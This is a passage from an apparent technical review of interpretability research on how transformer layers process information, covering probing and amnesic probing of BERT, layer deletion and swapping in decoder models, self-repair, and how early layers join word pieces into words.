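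These findings weaken the evidence from single-layer probes more than they weaken the evidence from the expected layer. The expected layer is calculated from cumulative probes, which already include all the lower layers, so each differential score is roughly a conditional score with those layers as the baseline. Of the probing scores, the differential score comes closest to measuring what a layer adds. But it lacks a comparison with random weights at each layer, and it can't distinguish computing a property from copying it.

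### Removing a property from BERT

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the property and observe the result. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the vectors of BERT-base. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another on what was left, and continued until the classifier did no better than always guessing the most frequent label. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the removal step is

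$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word prediction layer. If accuracy falls, the model may have used the property, but removing anything from a vector can lower accuracy. As a first control, they therefore removed the same number of random directions. As a second, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the prediction layer, to check whether the missing property could account for the drop in accuracy.

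The table shows the results, in per cent, for the last layer with no words masked. With nothing removed, word prediction was about 94% accurate.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of the most frequent label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
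| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, but removing the information about them slightly improves word prediction. Dependency labels have the lowest probe accuracy, yet removing the information about them harms word prediction the most. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the harm to word prediction ($p = 0.87$), and concluded that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses the property. A probe finds any pattern that predicts its labels, whereas word prediction depends only on the directions that the prediction layer responds to.

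The phrase boundaries support that conclusion better than the correlation does. Raw accuracy is a poor measure to correlate across these tasks, because on one of them always guessing "no entity" would score 86%. If we rank the six properties by how far the probe beats always guessing the most frequent label, the rank correlation with the loss is about 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish a relation, and the method removed up to 738 of the 768 dimensions for dependencies but only 22 for the ends of phrases. In some settings, probe scores may therefore be a rough guide to whether the model uses a property, but they can't establish that it uses any particular one.

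The large losses also depended on the removal method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. They compared the original procedure with mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, based on the average vector of each class.

| Property | Word prediction, original procedure | Same number of random directions | Word prediction, mean projection | Same number of random directions |
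|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original procedure, random removal did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine parts of speech, so those two results no longer count as evidence that BERT uses these properties. With mean projection, removing any of the three properties did more damage than random removal, but the losses were much smaller. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. BERT seems to use parts of speech to predict words, though far less than the original figures suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries.

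Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at each layer and then ran the remaining layers. With unmasked input, removing coarse parts of speech reduced performance most at layer 11, by 41 points. They contrast this with the pipeline claim, which assigns tagging to a low layer. With the predicted word masked, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, and entities mattered most at layer 4. They argue that this method reveals which layers are responsible for processing a property.

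Their own recovery test gives a reason for doubt. When a property was removed in the first seven layers of the unmasked version, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. When it was removed higher up, they lost 17 to 46 points. The damage at layer 11 may be large only because few layers remain to rebuild the property, so BERT could have computed it much earlier.

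### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Evidence that a model uses a component doesn't establish what the component contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic with clock times. For each head, Quirke tested whether removing it harms performance, whether a probe can read the task from its output, and whether restoring that output repairs the damage. The last test moved the output into a prompt that requested a different operation, to see whether the original operation would transfer with it.

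The output of one head in Qwen2.5-7B carried general features of the prompt and nothing specific to addition, although the head had looked like a good candidate for selecting the operation in time problems. Removing the group of five heads that it led lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control transfer between prompts with the same operation raised the corresponding score by 1.338.

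Eight heads or groups of heads were needed while the model processed the prompt, and none of them passed the transfer test. Some component may still select the operation, since the full test covered only attention heads and only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. A positive control raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the same intervention had no effect against an explicit instruction. The heads do matter for the task, so the failed transfers are evidence against the role assigned to them. The same caution applies to labels for whole layers, since a layer that BERT needs for coreference may only be preserving information that coreference depends on.

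### Evidence for "computed at layer $l$"

To show that BERT computes parts of speech at layer $l$, a study would need several kinds of evidence:

1. With a stated type of probe, parts of speech are easier to extract once the probe has access to layer $l$ than from all the lower layers together. The gain is larger than in a copy of the model with random weights, and it holds when the test examples are matched for context length.
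2. The gain comes from what layer $l$ itself adds. Replacing its attention and MLP outputs with those from another sentence changes the tag that a probe reads directly after the layer. Measuring there matters because later layers can rebuild what is missing, which also complicates layer deletion in decoders.
3. The layer derives the tag and doesn't just copy it. The tag is not already readable at another position that the layer's heads attend to, and changing the relevant cues in the layer's input, as from "the run" to "to run", changes the tag in its output.
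4. For layer $l$ to be a stage in the model's processing, later layers must also use the result. Changing "noun" to "verb" in the stream should change later predictions in the way a verb would, and by more than a random change of the same size. Lasri and colleagues did a test of this kind for grammatical number, where removing BERT's linear encoding harmed its choice of verb form. On the strongest reading of the pipeline claim, the outcome to measure is a later step such as coreference, whereas Elazar and colleagues measured word prediction.

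## The four-stage account of decoder models and its layer-deletion evidence

The stage claim about decoders began with interventions, unlike the pipeline claim about BERT, which began with probes. Lad and colleagues removed or rearranged layers in trained models and measured how much the predictions changed. This shows directly which layers a model needs, but tells us much less about what those layers do.

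### From three groups of neurons to four stages

The idea that decoders turn tokens into something more abstract and then back into tokens predates these experiments. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained decoders with a new activation function meant to make single neurons easier to interpret, then explored neurons in models with 16 to 64 layers. Many early neurons responded to words made of several tokens, such as one that activated on "ing" at the end of "Trending". The middle layers had more abstract neurons, including one that responded to numbers of people. Late neurons often did the reverse of early ones, helping to turn words back into tokens. One activated on the token "st" and raised the probability of "rag", which helps to spell out "stragglers".

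The researchers called this layout very preliminary. They described selected examples without a systematic survey, and they judged neurons by the texts that activated them most strongly. They later became more pessimistic about that method, because a neuron with one clear meaning at high activations may respond to other things at lower ones.

Lad and colleagues kept the first two parts of the layout and divided the last part in two. Each stage has a claimed function and some observable signs:

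| Stage | Claimed function | Observable signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines each token with its local context | Deleting or moving a layer does great damage; attention outputs are at their largest |
| Feature building | Refines features of the task and of the things mentioned | Probes for word sense improve; the provisional prediction is still far from the final one |
| Forming a prediction ("prediction ensembling") | Turns features into plausible next tokens | Prediction neurons become common; the provisional prediction approaches the final one faster |
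| Output sharpening | Suppresses irrelevant features and finalizes the distribution | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs are at their largest; deletion does more damage than in the middle |

Damage from deletion is a sign of the first and last stages only. The two middle stages depend on other evidence.

The first version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, for a 2024 workshop, covered eight models and called the stages universal. The 2025 version covers 16, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models released after the first version, and its abstract drops the word "universal". The abstract NeurIPS published also renames the last stage from "sharpening" to "residual calibration". The new name fits the evidence better, since the last layers of some Pythia models sometimes make the distribution flatter.

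### Deleting and swapping layers

The 16 models are four sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, three Phi models from Microsoft, three Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta. The smallest has 124 million parameters, and the largest is far smaller than current frontier models.

In each test, Lad and colleagues either deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers, without retraining the model. They then ran the altered model on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They measured the KL divergence between the altered and original output distributions, and how often the top-ranked token stayed the same. The two measures can disagree because the top-ranked token may stay the same while its probability falls sharply.

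The models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy after changes to the layers between the two ends of the stack. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it makes the predictions collapse. Removing one of the other layers still changes about one top prediction in 20 at the upper end of the range and more than one in four at the lower end.

Results for the last layer are mixed. Lad and colleagues report that removing or moving it breaks the model, much as it does with the first layer. But Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, treat it as known that models can still be fairly accurate without their last layer. The last layer's role therefore seems to vary more than the first layer's, between models or measures.

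The workshop abstract also states that models with more layers are more robust. This would be likely even if all layers within each model contributed equally, because one layer is 8% of the depth of the smallest GPT-2 and 2% of the depth of the largest. A fair comparison would delete the same share of layers from each model.

Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one of them. To see why, let $F$ and $G$ be what two adjacent layers add to the stream for a given input $h$:

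$$\text{original: } h + F(h) + G(h + F(h))$$
$$\text{swapped: } h + G(h) + F(h + G(h))$$
$$F \text{ deleted: } h + G(h)$$

If neither layer's output depends on what the other adds, then $G(h + F(h)) = G(h)$ and $F(h + G(h)) = F(h)$, so the swap changes nothing, whereas deleting $F$ still removes $F(h)$. A swap therefore tests whether neighbouring layers depend on each other, while deletion also removes the layer's own contribution. The small effect of swaps suggests that middle layers depend only weakly on their immediate neighbours. They may still depend on layers further down, which a swap leaves in place.

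Lad and colleagues also used cosine similarity to examine what a swapped layer adds to the stream in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. This measure is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the first half of the stack, the output of an MLP moved one place earlier was more similar to that of the layer it replaced than to its own usual output. This suggests that neighbouring MLPs do overlapping work and that position partly determines what they add. In the second half, an MLP's output mostly stayed the same when it was moved, and was nearly perpendicular to the outputs of its neighbours. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a change from repeated refinement to specialized computation, at about the border between building features and forming a prediction.

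The attention heads don't show the same change. In the second half of each model, their outputs become nearly perpendicular in Pythia but more alike in GPT-2. So the evidence for a boundary at mid-depth comes only from the MLPs of two models, and Lad and colleagues can't tell whether the differences between GPT-2 and Pythia come from the training method, the architecture or the number of layers.

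### Blocks of similar layers

Another kind of evidence leaves the model intact. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers arrange the same set of tokens in a similar way. The vectors for these tokens at one layer form the rows of a matrix $X$, and those at the other layer form the rows of $Y$. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

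where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. In decoders, neighbouring layers form blocks with high CKA inside each block and lower CKA between blocks, which is what one would expect if they worked in stages.

However, the residual stream itself produces part of this similarity. Each layer's output is its input plus an addition, so neighbouring layers score highly whenever the additions are small compared with the total, whatever they contain. A border between two blocks shows that the stream changes a great deal at that depth, which does not necessarily mean that the layers on either side have different functions.

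CKA also depends heavily on the dimensions with the largest variance. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) raises this problem for tabular foundation models, which are transformers that predict missing labels in tables of data. Four of the six models studied showed clear blocks, but in some cases two layers had a high cosine similarity and a low CKA, perhaps because attention heads had stretched a few dimensions. For example, if a layer has 100 uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance, stretching one of them tenfold lowers the layer's CKA with the original from 1 to about 0.20. A visible border between blocks could therefore come from changes in a few dimensions while most of the representation stays the same.

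### Gradual refinement, short paths and specialized circuits

Models' robustness to deleting a middle layer also fits accounts without stages. In one, called gradual refinement or iterative inference, the residual stream holds a provisional answer and each layer slightly reduces its error. Removing one of 20 small corrections should then do little harm.

Another account treats the model as an ensemble of paths. Each path from input to output passes through some layers and skips the others along the residual stream. If layers were linear, a model with 24 layers would be the sum of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths. Deleting one layer removes every path through it, which is half of all paths but only $k/24$ of those that pass through $k$ layers. If paths through three layers contributed most of the output, a deletion would remove an eighth of them. Real layers are not linear, so the sum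 is only an approximation, but it shows how a deep model could still work after any one middle layer is deleted.

Both accounts differ from the idea of specialized circuits, in which particular heads and neurons carry out different steps and later steps need the results of earlier ones. Rezaei Balef and colleagues treat circuits and gradual refinement as compatible, and the evidence Rushing and Nanda collect suggests that decoders use both.

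In one of their examples, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Some attention heads, the name movers, copy that name to the output. Heads in later layers normally do little on this task, but they start to copy names when researchers disable the name movers. They also copy names when they receive the stream that the name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream contains a signal that a task remains to be done, and that the first head able to do the task does it and removes the signal. Consistent with this, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less to the correct token when its input already contains its own output.

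Rushing and Nanda also give evidence, which they describe as anecdotal, against gradual refinement as a general account. Later components don't seem to replace the heads that attend to the previous token, or induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Dedicated heads may handle these basic operations because nearly every text needs them. Other circuits may be too complex to repeat across layers.

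Rezaei Balef and colleagues tested gradual refinement more directly by training three small tabular models: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one with a single layer applied up to six times. The single-layer model did clearly worse than the others, while the model with the repeated layer performed almost as well as the six-layer model. In this setting, a model can use depth without giving each layer its own weights. This does not rule out stages, because the same layer may do different things on its first and fifth passes, when its inputs differ. The experiment was also small and did not involve language.

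Lad and colleagues would not see gradual refinement as a rival to their whole account. They describe the feature building stage as iterative refinement and cite the overlap between neighbouring MLPs as evidence. Their distinctive claim is that the kind of refinement changes with depth, and a flat deletion curve cannot confirm or refute that.

### Self-repair after deletion

A small loss after deletion may also mean that later layers compensate for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter decoder. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first applies the unembedding to the layer's output to get its direct effect on the top token's score. The second replaces that output with outputs from other prompts, runs the remaining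 layers, and records how much the score changes.

For most layers and prompts, the second measure was smaller than the first, although it should be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt everything that depends on it. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. For example, when McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the correct answer than before. Other attention layers barely changed, but several MLPs that had been lowering the top token's score lowered it less. The developers had trained this model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation did not come from training with parts disabled.

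Rushing and Nanda measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

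Self-repair occurred in all the model families tested, mostly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head's original contribution on another.

Some of it requires no response from later layers at all. The final normalization divides the stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the scale falls to $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow:

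$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the scale falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

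Rescaling should affect Lad and colleagues' two measures differently. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the model's confidence, and so the KL divergence, but not the ranking of the tokens. Rescaling therefore explains little of the 72–95% figure, which depends on that ranking.

Another mechanism does involve later layers. Suppose one component adds $x$ to the score of a token, and a later one reacts by subtracting $0.7x$, leaving a net contribution of $0.3x$. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$, although the first component's direct effect was $x$. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this behavior to small sets of MLP neurons that differ from prompt to prompt. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases.

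Layers partly cancel each other in intact models too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and a minimum of −0.4. If both additions are equally long, a value of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and did not extend to layers further apart. In the decoder OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

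This pattern complicates the simplest version of gradual refinement, because some of what a layer writes lasts for only one more layer. It is also another possible reason that deleting a layer does little harm, since part of what the layer writes would have been lost anyway. But it can't be the general explanation for robust middle layers, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 or Phi, two of the model families that Lad and colleagues found to be robust.

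Because of self-repair, the deletion curve understates what middle layers do in the intact model. Deleting a layer that adds almost nothing can produce the same small loss as deleting one that other layers compensate for. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure the layer's direct effect and track what the later layers do after the deletion.

### Inputs that never occur in training

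Deletion can also overstate a layer's importance. Training adjusts each layer to the streams that the layers below it produce, and removing one layer's contribution may create a stream that no text could produce. Later layers may then behave erratically, and the resulting damage would include the effects of that behavior as well as the loss of what the deleted layer computed.

Rushing and Nanda recommend against zero ablation because it changes the length of the stream more than the alternatives do. They compared three replacements for the output of one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. The final scale fell on every token when the replacement was zeros, on 99% of tokens when it was the head's average output, and on 91% when it was the head's output from an unrelated text. Layer deletion sets a whole layer's output to zero, so the disturbance may be larger. Repeating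 the deletion experiments with outputs from other texts would show how much of the curve depends on using zeros. Swapping layers causes a related problem because both layers receive inputs from the wrong predecessor, but all the layers still contribute.

Self-repair makes a layer look less important than it is, and unfamiliar inputs make it look more important. The size of each effect probably varies with depth, because deleting an early layer leaves many later layers that could either repair the damage or make it worse. Differences in height along the curve are therefore an unreliable measure of how much each layer contributes.

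### The border in the middle and the damage at the first layer

The deletion results alone give no reason to propose four stages instead of three. The deletion curve has at most three parts: severe damage at the start, mild damage in the middle, and often greater damage at the end. The feature-building and prediction-forming stages both fall in the mild part, with no step between them. Lad and colleagues use other evidence to place the boundary between these stages near the middle of the stack, mainly the rise of prediction neurons and the faster approach to the final prediction.

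The clearest result in the study is that performance collapses when the first layer is deleted, but this shows only that the model needs that layer. It may need the layer to join word pieces. The layer might also convert the embeddings into a form that all later layers need, in which case deleting it would do as much harm on a text made entirely of single-token words.

Tabular models make this alternative more plausible. They have no word pieces to join, yet Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that skipping an early layer did the most damage in them too. Later layers could make up for most other deletions but generally not for the loss of the first layer. TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process their input more thoroughly before it reaches the first of these layers, tolerated the loss of early layers better. The researchers conclude that early layers mainly map the encoded input to a representation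 suited to the residual stream. Deleting the first layer can therefore cause severe damage even in a model that does no detokenization, though tabular models differ from decoders in many ways, and the first layer of a language model may still do something else.

Lad and colleagues offer separate evidence for detokenization, including attention heads that gather the pieces of a word at its last token. They also acknowledge that averages over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. This matters most for the first layer. If its main function is to join word pieces, deleting it should do more harm after words split into several tokens than after single-token words, and an average over a million tokens can't show whether it does.

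## Detokenization in the first layers

Detokenization joins the tokens of a word or name into one representation. A decoder can complete this only at the word's or name's last token or later, because the causal mask prevents each position from receiving information from later tokens. For example, if the tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian", the vector at "Libert" receives nothing from "arian".

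Evidence for detokenization has to show that a model treats the pieces of one word differently from neighbouring words. Successful part-of-speech tagging does not show this, because a probe might guess "noun or adjective" from the ending "arian" alone, without any information about which word it belongs to. General sensitivity to context does not show it either. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found early neurons that responded to the word "die" only in German, only in Dutch or only in Afrikaans, but "die" is already a complete word. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) also identified hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text.

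### From "Libert" and "arian" to one word

The "Libertarian" example comes from the 2022 study by Elhage, Hume and colleagues that introduced the term, in which some neurons responded to this pair of tokens. In the proposed mechanism, an attention head at "arian" gives a high weight to the previous position and copies information about "Libert" into the vector at "arian". MLP neurons then respond to the combination. In an invented example, a neuron receives 1 from "arian", 1 from a copied "Libert" and a constant offset of −1.5, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For "Hungarian" the sum is −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0. For "Libertarian" the sum is 0.5, so the neuron adds its output vector to the stream.

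In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a few MLP neurons at a time, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that each activated for many unrelated word sequences, so a probe could recognize a compound such as "social security" only by combining several of these neurons. This overlapping code lets a model represent more word combinations than it has neurons. Based on the sizes of the weights and biases, they suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses it much more than the rest.

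For the attention step, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running it on any text. GPT-2 adds a token embedding $e_i$ and a position embedding $p_i$ at each position $i$, and normalization divides the sum by its spread $\sigma_i$. A head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ then splits into six terms, including these two:

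$$\frac{e_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{p_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

$W$ combines the head's query and key weights. The left term measures how well two tokens match, and the right term depends mainly on their positions. GPT-2 splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". In head 4, with "tarian" as the current token, "Liber" had the highest matching score in the vocabulary. In head 7, "iens" matched best with "sap" (as in "sapiens") and next best with "Al" (as in "Aliens"). The position terms favour nearby tokens, so the highest attention tends to go to a good match close by.

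Kamoda and colleagues then tested whether the matching scores picked out tokens that often precede the current one in web text. Head 7 did best, with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. However, frequent pairs include separate words as well as pieces of one word, so this result doesn't isolate detokenization. They also point out that the model should switch off attention to the previous token for single-token words, but leave open how GPT-2 does this.

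Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer pays to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens in actual text. Early layers concentrate on nearby tokens, and later layers do so less and less. In Pythia 2.8B they also identified a "subjoiner" head (layer 2, head 5). They gave the model 16-token inputs, some ending in a four-token word such as "circumnavigate". In these, the word's last token attended most strongly to its first, a pattern absent from the other inputs. This shows which position the head reads from, but not whether the model forms a representation of the word.

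### Recovering the word from its last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested for such a representation in several ways, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers:

| Test on the vector at the last piece | Best result | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real words from shuffled pieces | 89% | 13 |
| Matching an artificially split word to its own single-token embedding | over 80% | 15 |
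| Getting the model to repeat a naturally split word | 64% | 5–7 |

For the first test, they made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words while keeping endings at the end. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, the same classifier reached only 61%, so the result depends on the word being complete. For the second, they split words like "cats" into "ca" and "ts" and checked which input embedding was closest to the vector at "ts". For the third, they inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt to repeat a word. If Llama 2 then produced all the pieces of the original word, that vector must have contained enough information to identify the word.

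The best layers differ because matching an embedding requires the vector to resemble the model's input format, which could take more layers than joining the pieces. The peak at layer 15 is therefore weak evidence that joining takes 15 layers. For 22.6% of the naturally split words, the repetition test failed at every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their term for the set of words it can recover from pieces. Alternatively, the model may represent some of them in a form that the prompt can't bring out.

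To test the MLPs' role, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". In about 5% of layers, they then removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had almost no effect. This test is partly circular, because they used resemblance to the word both to choose what to remove and to measure the result. In a second test, which avoids this problem, they split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after removing the outputs that resembled the country's name.

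If the last piece comes to represent the whole word, information about the separate pieces might become less important. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. In the early layers, accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply at the last piece of a multi-token word, and not at other tokens. They call this drop erasure and interpret it as a trace of word formation. But the information may still be present, because a linear probe can also fail when later additions to the residual stream obscure it or change its form.

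### Exchanging the contributions of attention and the MLP

The most direct evidence comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which split words that Llama 2 7B normally processes as one token into two pieces. Near the top of the model, the vector at the last piece had a cosine similarity to the unsplit word's vector of 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or". A poor split also affected the output. After "advance" + "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" began a new word.

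Because "poor" and "error" end in the same piece here, any difference between them at that piece must come from attention to the first piece. Busigin and Pinter replaced one component's output in the failed split with its output from the successful one, then measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. Replacing the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) moved the result 53% of the way on average. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output moved it only 1% of the way, while replacing the MLP output of layer 1 moved it 53%. This supports the two-step mechanism, in which attention supplies the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last one.

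They also ran a control to separate joining from general mixing. With ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same exchange of attention outputs closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The exchange also increased how often the top prediction for the failed splits matched that for the unsplit word, from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases. Using an attention output from an unrelated word gave 3.9%.

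Busigin and Pinter chose pairs in which one split worked much better than the other, so their percentages don't describe typical words. Their method also requires a single-token version of each word for comparison, and rare words and most technical terms don't have one. Kaplan and colleagues tested naturally split words but didn't exchange components in this way.

The two studies disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word, although they allow that several vectors may combine to form it. Busigin and Pinter argue against discrete retrieval because similarity changed gradually, with no threshold, as they scaled the MLP's output. That argument is weak, because a retrieved vector would also have a gradual effect if researchers added it a tenth at a time.

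### How many layers joining takes

In Llama 2 7B, the vector at the last piece alone closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces of longer words pass on information from the first piece, each about one layer later than the piece before it. Busigin and Pinter repeated the measurement on eleven other models. For seven of the twelve models, the table gives the first layer (counted from 0) at which the vector closed at least 80% of the gap.

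| Model | Layers | Position encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | distance penalty | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | learned | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

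Rotary encoding and BLOOM's distance penalty give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. Learned encoding, as in GPT-2, instead adds a separate vector for each absolute position. Busigin and Pinter suggest that heads in models with learned encoding must first identify which token comes just before the current one, which would take extra layers. They have not tested this explanation, but it fits all twelve models, whereas size, depth and training data do not separate the fast models from the slow ones.

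For models with rotary encoding, these results support the claim that joining happens in the early layers, though it takes several of them. The claim fits the other models less well. Joining a four-piece word takes about a third of the model's depth in GPT-2 XL and more than half in BLOOM, which overlaps with the layers where Lad and colleagues expect predictions to form. The GPT-2 results also show that attending to the right piece does not by itself complete the joining. Heads in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 already favour matching pieces, but in GPT-2 XL the vector after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap.

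All twelve models date from 2019 to 2024. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) extended the repetition test to newer models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and the Qwen3.5 family, and to 14 languages. Splitting matters more in some of these languages than in English. For example, Qwen3 needs about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia as for the same text in English. Mehta and colleagues found that the models often recover intermediate pieces before the whole word. When the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", "Lay" can be recovered at "ay" in the first layer and "Layla" at "la" in the fifth. This fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that the process is gradual in longer words. But Mehta and colleagues did not exchange attention or MLP outputs, so it remains untested whether the two components divide the work in Qwen as they do in Llama 2.

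### Names and phrases

Some of the same signs appear for names whose parts are complete words. In GPT-2's first layer, head 7 matches "Jackson" most strongly with "Peter", followed by "Jesse" and "Michael". Feucht and colleagues found erasure at the last token of names such as "Star Wars", in short factual prompts and in Wikipedia articles. A name often can't be identified before its last token, since "Space" could begin "Space Needle" or "Space Station".

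The evidence for other phrases is weaker. Feucht and colleagues used the drop in probe confidence between layers 1 and 9 to divide texts into likely units. On Wikipedia, 44.9% of the multi-token sequences they recovered from Llama 2 were words or names, but the method found less than 2% of all the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times larger, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. The others included plausible units, such as "gold medalists", and fragments, such as "an unincorpor". Erasure is therefore a common sign of joining in words and names, but not a reliable way to identify what a model has joined.

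### Whether the first layer depends only on the current token

Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding and write that it is "only" a function of the current token. Taken literally, this is wrong for any standard decoder, because the first layer includes attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. It is true of one component in some models. GPT-2 and Llama run attention first and pass the result to the MLP, while Pythia runs both in parallel on the same input, so the attention output $a_0$ does not enter the first MLP:

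$$m_0 = \text{MLP}_0(\text{Norm}(h_0))$$

In Pythia, $h_0$ is just the token's embedding, since rotary encoding applies position only inside attention. The first MLP therefore produces the same output for a token wherever it occurs, although the first layer as a whole depends on context through $a_0$. In GPT-2, the first MLP also depends on context, so its neurons can respond to the surrounding text.

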